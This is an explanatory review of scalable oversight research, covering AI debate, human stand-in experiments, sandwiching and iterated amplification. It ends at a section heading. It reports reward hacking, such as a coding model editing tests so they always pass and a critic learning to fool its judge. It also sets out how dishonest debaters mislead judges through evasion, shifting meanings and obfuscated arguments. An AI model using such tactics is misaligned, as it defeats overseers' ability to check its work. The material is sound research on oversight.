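# Which component capabilities to build before a scalable oversight protocol can be tested

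## Scalable oversight protocols and what it takes to test one

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. The supervisor may be a person, or a weaker AI model standing in for one. In much of today's training, a model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works only to the extent that the grader can tell good work from bad. Researchers have proposed several protocols to help the grader. A protocol is a fixed procedure that sets who produces, criticises and judges an answer, and what earns a reward. The best known is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge and receive a reward for winning.

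Three researchers at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018, when no AI model could hold one. Researchers began by building parts of the protocol, and the first trials that trained capable models in full debates date from 2026.

### The supervision problem

Suppose a company trains a coding model by giving it broken programs and rewarding it whenever the repaired program passes its tests. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on debate, says that if the training environment is even slightly misconfigured, the model often edits the tests so that they always pass and leaves the program broken.

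A programmer who read the change would catch this one. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (fragments of words), and no person can read that much at the speed training requires. Tests also do not measure whether code is easy to maintain. A second AI model could do the grading, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), but convincing such a judge is often easier than doing the task. The result is usually called reward hacking. The model raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors while its work gets no better, or gets worse.

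*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate the easiest tasks, such as picking up a block. For others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, the person cannot perform the task but can recognise a good performance. For the hardest tasks, the person cannot recognise a good answer either. A system that points out flaws would help, but a claimed flaw may be wrong, and so may the objection to it. Debate lets this chain of claims and objections continue.

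### How a debate works

In the 2018 design, both agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The instruction might be to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), so neither benefits from leaving the other's false statements unchallenged.

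Training works by self-play. Copies of one model debate each other, and the algorithm reinforces the winning side's behavior, so each side faces a stronger opponent as it improves. Programs that mastered Go and chess learned the same way. After training, users need only the opening answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. The judge starts to favour Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one player no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The debate has followed only one path through the tree of possible arguments, but if both players are strong, its outcome is evidence about the whole tree.

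Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim is true, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

The theoretical support comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose the judge is a fast, error-free procedure H. Without help, the judge can answer only questions that are quick to solve. If one agent may supply evidence x about a question q for the judge to check, the judge can answer questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which make up the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with any y, the form becomes "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". If the number of rounds grows polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play lets the judge answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial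 amount of memory, which computer scientists believe is far larger than NP.

Counting primes is an example of how such a weak judge can be enough. Alice states how many primes lie below some huge number and how many lie in each half of that range. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that half, and the process repeats until the dispute is about a single number and the judge checks whether it is prime.

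The theorem assumes a judge who makes no mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power. It also does not show whether training would find optimal play. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both agents learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies, so that one of them can go back to lying and win for a while.

### The pixel experiment

The language models available in 2018 were too weak to test the debate proposal. OpenAI's announcement of the work that year, *AI safety via debate*, called natural language modelling "insufficient for this task". Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* likewise explains that the work was limited to concepts and a toy experiment because it came before GPT-2, one of the first large language models to attract wide attention. Debate is also meant for systems that reason better than their judge, and in 2018 machines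 were weaker than people at most things. The researchers therefore used a debater who "knows more" than the judge as a substitute for one who "thinks better".

The experiment in *AI safety via debate* (2018) used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that the researchers had already trained to identify a digit from six random non-black pixels, or four in a second version. Two debaters saw the whole image. One announced the true digit, the other a false one, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge. Neither could fake a pixel, though the liar could choose misleading ones. At the end, the judge scored the two announced digits, and the debater with the higher score won.

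A search program, rather than a trained model, played both debaters. It looked ahead through possible moves, with 10,000 simulated continuations for each move, and had full access to the judge during the search. The liar could try all nine wrong digits for each image and needed only one to convince the judge.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar commits to a digit | Debate, liar may change story |
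|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The commonly quoted rise from 59.4% to 88.9% somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge chose among ten digits on its own but only between two when both claims were fixed in advance. In the last column, the judge still chooses among all ten digits after a debate, and the gain is 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. However, that version lets the liar avoid committing to a claim in advance, which the real protocol would not allow.

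The successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, probably because the rules let debaters point only to non-black pixels, so an honest debater could not point to the dark spot that would have ruled out an 8.

Debate in natural language was still a "proposal only", in the paper's words. No debater had learned anything, nobody had made an argument in words, and no person had judged a debate except in informal games where people argued over pictures of cats and dogs.

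### What debate needs from its participants

A debate in words requires much more of the debaters and the judge. In the 2018 design, both debaters have the same job. Many later versions instead have a proposer, who gives an answer, and a critic, who looks for flaws in it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in both roles. If a fraction r of the judge's votes accepted the proposer's answer, the proposer's reward was r and the critic's was 1 − r, before penalties for things like excess length.

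A component capability is a skill that a protocol needs from one of its participants. Debaters need decomposition, the ability to break a large claim into smaller ones until the dispute reaches something the judge can settle. They need citation, the ability to support a claim about the world with a passage the judge can check. They also need persuasive argument, because a debater who is right is not rewarded for it unless the judge is convinced. The critic needs critique, the ability to find a real flaw and state it so that the judge can see it. The judge needs calibration, which means that the probabilities it assigns to statements match how often those statements prove true.

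Calibration matters for the debaters too. Some good arguments combine many weak pieces of evidence, and a rule that one exposed flaw loses the debate would make all of them lose. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the speaker had overstated it. The judge has to follow that rule even when the losing side made the more moving speech, and has to give up a prior belief when the argument goes against it. The debaters must also be roughly equal in strength, or the stronger one can tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute.

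In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving, who was at DeepMind by then, told Filan in 2022, "I still haven't implemented the full system". He described his group's recent papers as pieces of that system. One piece was citation, which is needed because an argument has to end in facts that somebody can check, and the facts that everyone already knows support only a limited range of arguments.

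### Giving the judge a handicap

A test of debate needs debaters who have an advantage over the judge and experimenters who know the right answer. The advantage can come from information asymmetry, in which the debaters can see a text that the judge cannot. The pixel game is an extreme case of this. It can also come from capability asymmetry, in which the judge sees everything but reasons less well than the debaters. For example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. Its judges were AI models that rank lower on benchmarks and people who were not experts in the subject.

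Hiding a text from the judge is easy, and it guarantees that the debaters know something the judge doesn't. But it may test the wrong thing, since a debate can then succeed merely because the debaters quote the text to the judge. The gap between advanced AI and its judges is likely to include reasoning ability, so a good result with a hidden text may not carry over. Irving described the problem to Quanta Magazine by asking, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?"

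Debate also needs a baseline for comparison. The usual one is consultancy, where a single AI system argues for one answer unopposed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), as in many experiments since, the consultant argues for the correct answer only half the time. This makes consultancy a weak baseline. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) observe in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating it only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Open consultancy, in which the consultant picks the answer, is a fairer comparison, and so is the judge working alone.

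### Four levels of test

The experiment that takes the fewest resources tests a component alone, for example by checking whether the quoted passage supports the claim or whether the critic finds the bug. It doesn't require an opponent or a judge whose verdict determines anyone's reward.

The next most expensive test is to run the protocol without training, by prompting existing models to play the roles and recording the verdicts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, did this on nine tasks, with about five million calls to large language models (LLMs). They acknowledged the limits of this kind of test. The theoretical guarantees for debate apply only to debaters that have converged in training, and a model that is merely prompted to argue well has not yet had any incentive to discover other ways to sway the judge.

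An imitation of training applies some of that pressure without changing the model. The common method is best-of-N: draw N outputs and keep the one that scores highest. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, built a thorough version in 2026, with 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. Write J(a, c) for the judge's belief that answer a is correct after reading critique c. A perfect critic picks the c that makes J(a, c) smallest, and a perfect proposer picks the a that holds up best against it:

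max over a of ( min over c of J(a, c) )

Selecting from the samples approximates training. The group regards a positive result as necessary but not sufficient for real training to work. Selection works one question at a time, so it can miss a trick that fools the judge on every question, and training might well reinforce that trick. Even "necessary" seems to me too strong as a general rule, since training can gradually reach behaviour that the starting model would almost never produce.

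Real training updates the model on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues (2024) called this "the full setup required to test scalable oversight methods". *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) moved toward this setup, using reading questions with the story hidden from the judge. The 2026 runs used no hidden text and let the proposer write its own answers.

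### Three measures of success

Most early experiments report the judge's accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use an invented protocol called OpenTrust to show how this measure can mislead. In OpenTrust, the AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. If the system is right 90% of the time, so is the judge, even though no oversight has taken place. They prefer to measure how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference in log scores is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Under OpenTrust the difference is zero, because the judge believes both agents equally.

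The quality of the reward labels means, more narrowly, how well the judge sorts the proposer's own answers into correct and incorrect. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) scores the judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect answers separately and averages the two, so that a judge cannot do well by approving everything. The paper also distinguishes rejecting a good answer, which only withholds a reward, from approving a bad one, which rewards the model for bad reasoning.

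Another result to measure is the trained proposer's accuracy, meaning how often its answers are right after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment and discard the rest of the debate, so this is the result that matters to them.

A protocol can do well on one measure and badly on another. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, judges of reading questions were more accurate under open consultancy than under debate with a freely chosen answer. The consultant picked the right answer 88% of the time, so judges who agreed with it were usually right. But when the model picked the wrong answer, judges did much better under debate, and reward labels need to be right in those cases.

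The accuracy of the judge's labels can also diverge from the accuracy of the proposer's answers. In a 2026 training run by Wells and colleagues, the proposer's answers improved while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. This can happen if the judge rejects most answers but rejects wrong ones slightly more often, because correct answers then still earn more reward on average. A judge may also label an untrained model's answers accurately but fail on answers from a model trained to win its approval.

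For most of the years between 2018 and 2026, no capable proposer trained by debate existed, so researchers could not measure one. They used proxy milestones instead, which are measured results on a component or an easy-to-run test, taken as signs that the whole protocol would work. Which component should they have built first, and what would success on it have shown?

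## Testing protocols with human stand-ins

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed using people in place of the missing components, so that experiments could start before any of them were built. Two people would debate and a third would judge, with no machine learning involved. Researchers who study computer interfaces use a similar method, the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a person plays the part of software that does not exist yet, although that person is hidden and the debaters and judge would not need to be.

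Irving and Askell were mainly concerned about the judge. They thought debate would amplify the judge's existing tendencies. A judge who drops a bias once someone points it out pushes debaters toward honesty, while a judge who likes having the bias confirmed rewards debaters who pander to it. They guessed that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, but they did not know whether people are above it. Experiments with people could test this, and the results should partly hold even if AI algorithms change, because the judges will still be human.

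A useful test is hard to design. It needs a right answer known to the experimenters and a wrong one that the judge finds plausible. A complete proof must be too long to fit in the debate, or the honest side could write it out. The judge also needs some facts to check, since nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss that only the debaters saw.

Human debaters may also be easier to catch lying than AI systems. In one informal game, two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge at the end. The honest player usually won. But the judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. People struggle to invent details that quickly, but an AI system might not. Irving and Askell worried most that a protocol would work with people and then fail with machines,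 and they thought a failure with people might be easier to believe than a success.

They also staged a few debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with laypeople as judges. In one, the judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater never learned what had gone wrong. They let the judges ask questions throughout the next debate, and all of them picked the debater arguing for what both experts believed.

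### Physics debates at OpenAI

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a longer series of debates that OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require little mathematics but a careful grasp of the concepts. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

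The team first planned to show debate transcripts to crowd workers and compare their accuracy with that of workers who had read a single explanation. But the workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on each one. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion away from the weak part of the argument.

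So the team changed the rules. Each debater now made a few short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with only one of the disputed claims. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute.

This exposed another trick, which was to switch between two meanings of a term. In a puzzle about an iceberg with air trapped inside, a dishonest debater could argue that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but then the water need not spill. If the term also includes the trapped air, the displacement does not increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the half of the argument under attack, and the honest debater had too few words to explain the switch.

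The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question copies of the opponent taken at the moment the opponent made a statement, so the copies know nothing of what came later. If the opponent had not settled on a meaning, the copies' answers will conflict, and the debater can quote them to the judge. In theory this is a large gain, since it extends the problems a fast judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains it. AI systems are easy to copy, but with people the team had to approximate copying, for example by replaying the debate from the point where someone's answer had shifted.

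### Obfuscated arguments

These rules dealt with evasion and ambiguity, but they did not solve a problem that Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater could often build what they called an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong.

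Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Does it have any prime factors other than itself? The honest debater says yes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, without revealing its factors, and a mathematical proof shows that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says no, picks some number X, and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
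2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

Together these claims imply the false conclusion, so at least one of them is false. The honest debater has to choose one to attack but can't tell which is false, because the example assumes that neither side can factor the number. A debater who always knew which range contained a factor could find the factor by repeatedly splitting the range.

The honest debater can only guess which half contains a factor. Suppose the dishonest debater divides the disputed range in this way for 20 rounds, and both halves look equally likely each time. The chance of guessing right every time is (1/2)^20, or roughly one in a million. After even one wrong guess, the debate ends on the true claim that some tiny range contains no factor, so the dishonest debater wins.

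If the judge instead distrusts any long argument that might contain an error, the honest debater loses, because the opponent can say that the proof about the primality test has a mistake somewhere without saying where. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, one debater who says it is very probably sound, and another who says it probably isn't. Checking one step at random will almost never tell the cases apart.

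Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that a proof of this kind is much easier to check than a search for factors, so failing to find a mistake in it is better evidence that there is none. The honest debater had no such reply for the physics questions. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied, and they described the method. To defend a false answer, the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and is about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts both the sub-claim and the step from it to the answer, then repeats the procedure on each.

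Honest arguments could look much the same. Barnes and Christiano started writing out two, and each had about 30 steps before it was half complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single step, which the pair thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

The theorem behind debate avoids this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or still holds if a few of its steps are wrong. The later essay *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the underlying gap, which is that a computation can be short in steps an AI system can judge but too long for the system ever to write out in steps a person can judge.

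Irving and others had raised the general worry several years earlier. The human debates then showed that people can often produce such arguments in ordinary language, about icebergs and toy trains. Theorists have looked for protocols that avoid the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed one, prover-estimator debate, in 2025.

### Reading-comprehension debates

The OpenAI team had given up on statistical comparisons because they were slow. A group at New York University did use them, collecting many short judgments on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction.

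In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 experienced writers read stories and argued for either a correct or an incorrect answer to questions about them. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The judges were 194 crowd workers who had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations from both sides, and some saw the arguments as well. On the roughly half of questions whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, the quotations raised accuracy from 68.0% to 73.3%, but adding the arguments did not raise it further (71.7%).

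*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals because the researchers suspected that earlier arguments had failed to help judges by not responding to each other. They kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges, gave them up to five minutes for each judgment, and let them abstain. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When they also saw arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, but the difference was not significant. When the incentives favored abstaining below 75% confidence, the error rates were almost identical, at 13.7% and 13.3%.

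The next attempt, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had a positive result. Julian Michael and colleagues recruited 12 members of the university's debate team, who debated and judged between February and August 2023 along with six of the researchers and a master's student. The judge saw only the passages of the story that the debaters chose to quote. After each round the judge could ask questions, and could continue the debate as long as they liked for a small deduction in points. The rest of the judge's score was the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, which heavily penalized confidence in a wrong one.

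Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The team estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, human judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two.

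### What changed between the studies

Michael's team thought hiding the story from the judge was one reason for the different outcome. A judge who can skim the text may learn more from it than from the debaters, and so pay them little attention. The debaters also had to expect a reply to anything they said, and the judge could press them for an answer.

The number of rounds alone is a less likely explanation. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges were as accurate after one round as after two. But those debaters were trained models, and a fixed second round differs from a debate that might continue after any round.

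The comparison also changed, which may matter just as much. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments add anything to the quotations that come with them. Michael's team asked whether debate beats consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one adviser, who is assigned to lie in half the cases. No one in their 2023 study judged from the quotations alone. The findings are therefore compatible, because an opponent may protect the judge from a liar even if the debaters' prose adds nothing to their evidence.

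Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges did better when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one. GPT-4 also supplied less than half as much new quotation per round as people did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Consultancy therefore looked good because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving the judge, and its weak debating made debate look mediocre.

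Without the human debates, researchers could easily have blamed the protocol for the model's missing skills. This seems the strongest case for stand-ins, and later work supports it. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate between language models had an advantage when the judge could not see the story.

The human result also has weaknesses. The difference between debate and consultancy was only just significant (p = 0.04). The team added consultancy in June and GPT-4 in July, and the pool of debaters changed over the months, so the conditions were not perfectly matched. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. Better debaters and stricter rules might prevent many of these errors, but better debaters would also be better at lying.

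Samuel Bowman, one of the researchers, said in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions after the students had come in for several hours a week for months. He found the overall result "somewhat reassuring and also somewhat worrying".

### Sandwiching

People can also stand in for the weak supervisor while a real model does the work. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in 2021 under the name sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only check the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give sound medical advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.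 The model's training data includes far more medical research than any doctor has read, but also much outdated research and misinformed discussion.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model, and then a different 100 without it. One group had questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The other had QuALITY questions, which are about stories, and five minutes for each story.

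| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored higher than either they or the model did alone. They learned to trust it on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On the stories, they asked it for quotations that they could look up. However, they were sometimes confidently wrong. The pooled vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, and only 81% of those answers were correct.

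The experiment departed from Cotra's plan by replacing the experts with an answer key and not letting participants retrain the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which removed part of the difficulty of oversight, namely not knowing whether a method is working. Bowman and colleagues excluded the best of the five people in each group because that person did not need the model. Without help, the excluded person scored 84% in the MMLU group and 89% in the QuALITY group. Excluding them makes sense for a sandwiching test, but it also removes people whom the model might have failed to help.

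This study shows that suitable tasks existed in 2022, which had been in doubt, but it provides little evidence about debate because no opponent challenged the model. Such tasks remained hard to find, and Julian Michael explained in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that this is why so many experiments use a hidden story instead.

### Models in place of human judges

Human judges are slow, and each can judge a question only once, because after that they know the answer. Most experimenters since 2024 have therefore used a weaker AI model as the judge. Carro and colleagues tested that substitution in October 2026 by having both human and AI judges evaluate debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

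The debates covered 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Judges picked a statement and gave their confidence before and after the debate. The researchers recruited people so that about half started with a false belief about the general subject, such as the belief that supersonic airliners never existed. The researchers collected 507 human judgments across all conditions.

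Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate's gain is statistically significant, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished not far above it. Pooling several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, helped more, raising group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The model judges showed no consistent pattern. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and that of the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other commercial models hardly changed. The researchers also instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief, to make them more like the human judges. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained 7 and 10 points from debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell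 from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was given the false belief.

The commercial models finished well above the human participants when judging from their own beliefs, so the results don't show that people are better judges. The models had probably seen the facts in training, so they had little to learn from the debate. When the researchers assigned a model a false belief, they instructed it both to answer from that viewpoint and to abandon it if the debate was convincing enough, and those instructions can conflict. The commercial judges and the debaters were also fairly close in ability.

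For these reasons, a weaker model is an unreliable substitute for a person. The experiment measures how much a debate improves the judge's verdict, which depends heavily on what the judge already knew. A null result with a model judge may show nothing about how people would do. In the training runs of 2026, however, a model also judges during training. Its failures there count directly against the method because it is the actual judge.

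### The limits of human debaters

Irving and Askell wanted to measure how accurate the judge is when the debaters are as good as possible. Human experiments fall far short of that, because a few students practising for some months will not search for dishonest strategies as thoroughly as training by self-play would. Michael's team acknowledged that its judges may have done well partly because the dishonest debaters missed their best arguments. The team could not easily check this, since it would have had to invent those arguments and guess whether the judge would fall for them.

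The work is also slow. The 2023 study took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results and produced 413 debates and consultancies. Testing many versions of the rules this way would take decades.

Failures in experiments with people also need careful interpretation, although Irving and Askell suggest they are easier to believe. The two null results of 2022 came from experiments in which judges could skim the story themselves, and they did not settle whether debate works. The obfuscated arguments problem has held up better because it came with an explanation. It arises because debaters cannot search the whole of a long argument, a limit that applies to AI systems as much as to people. For the same reason, Barnes and Christiano expected the problem to limit protocols other than debate. It also threatens iterated amplification, in which people break a hard question into easier ones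 and a model learns to give answers consistent with the pieces. If one piece is wrong and nobody can tell which, the final answer is wrong too.

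## Breaking tasks into parts, from amplification to book summaries

Iterated amplification can't begin without decomposition, although a judge can settle a short enough debate without much of it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed amplification for questions that no person can answer or grade alone.

### Iterated amplification

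The method uses a person, H, and a model, X. Given a question, H thinks of useful subquestions, asks a copy of X each one, reads the replies and writes an answer to the original question. X then learns to predict the answers that H and the copies produce together, so that one copy can do what the whole group did before. H then repeats the process with copies of the improved X.

At first X answers at random, so it learns only what H can answer alone. H can then handle slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones X has learned to answer. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a huge team of people who each did a small piece of the work.

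Suppose H has to compare two designs for a city's transit system. H might ask copies of X which design is more useful, how their costs compare, and what risks each carries. The cost question splits again into construction, maintenance and disruption. Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as how much disruption the city should accept, and X has to learn those along with the facts.

The only standard for a good answer in this training is the way H splits questions and combines replies. If H and several copies of X do no better than one copy, X has nothing to learn from them, so decomposition is the first capability to build. The splitting need not be efficient. Ten copies that together do 10% better than one would be enough.

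The 2018 experiments used five toy problems and replaced H with a hand-written program, so they did not test whether people can meet this requirement. In one problem, X must work out where an item ends up after, for example, 40 repetitions of a fixed shuffle of 64 items. The program splits this into finding where the item is after 20 shuffles and where an item in that position goes after 20 more. X learned all five problems almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program per problem, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct examples. So the training works when somebody already has a good decomposition. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

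### Ought's experiments with people

Ought (2018), a non-profit research organisation, looked for evidence on that question by having people do the work. It called the idea factored cognition, in which a group solves a hard problem even though each member sees only a small piece of it.

In late 2018 Ought held seven one-hour online sessions with seven to ten participants each, mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Participants usually had 90 seconds to work on each piece of a question. A question that takes one reader five to ten minutes took the group at least an hour or two, so they finished only a few. Ought judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It expected participants to master these questions with more time and practice, but doubted that the sessions had reached the hardest part of the problem.

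Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes a second experiment from that autumn, in which people worked in sequence instead of through a tree of subquestions. Each of 103 programmers could spend ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle before handing their notes and code to someone new. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The programmers started 40 puzzles and solved four, in about 48 hours of total work. On one puzzle, a faulty line of code went uncorrected to the end of a chain of 41 people. Goldhaber and Evans drew only a weak conclusion, since the programmers were new to the format and 15 of the puzzles had chains of five people or fewer. One programmer recalled making the most progress when someone earlier in the chain had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

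In 2019 Ought switched from dividing the task to dividing the evaluation of finished answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that dividing the task produced enormous trees of subtasks, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. If an expert or a model can already answer the question, people need to divide only the checking.

In the new experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters chose between two answers to a question about an album review, one from an honest expert and one from a malicious expert. Both experts had read the review. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts gave competing answers to each one, and a new judge chose between them in the same way. These trees of questions grew too, and one reached 42 subquestions and 195 assignments over more than two months without producing a verdict. Ought then had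 the experts agree on one branch to explore and concede the rest, which is close to what happens in a debate. It reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

Ought (2020) published numbers from a simpler version that used 49 claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. Experts who had read the reviews considered 24 of the claims true and 25 false. One expert supported each claim with subclaims and quotations, and another picked quotations to rebut each step. Each judgment covered a single step, and the procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

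| What the judges evaluated | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 55% | 2 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Claim with quotations | 65% | 9 of 24 | 2 of 25 |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 69% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose each row's cut-off for passing a step after seeing the data. Two other cut-offs gave accuracies of 59% and 55% for the full arguments, and rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Ought could not tell whether the subclaims had helped.

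Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and many steps were still difficult. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and the judges didn't notice that the subclaims never linked the excitement to the politics. The rebutting expert could answer only with quotations, which can't easily show that something is missing. Under one cut-off, nine false claims got through, and for eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence.

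Ought ended this line of work at the end of 2019, before trying the deeper trees it hoped would do better. Its attempts to automate the splitting were also at an early stage. It trained GPT-2 to break up questions such as which role a certain actress plays in *Finding Nemo*. The resulting system looked up the pieces on Google and answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

EleutherAI, another research group, tested the larger GPT-3 on nested arithmetic. With one level of nesting, working in steps raised accuracy from 15% to 66%. With three levels, it raised accuracy from less than 2% to only 17%. Working in steps helped at every depth but became less reliable as the number of steps grew, because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong.

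### Summarising books

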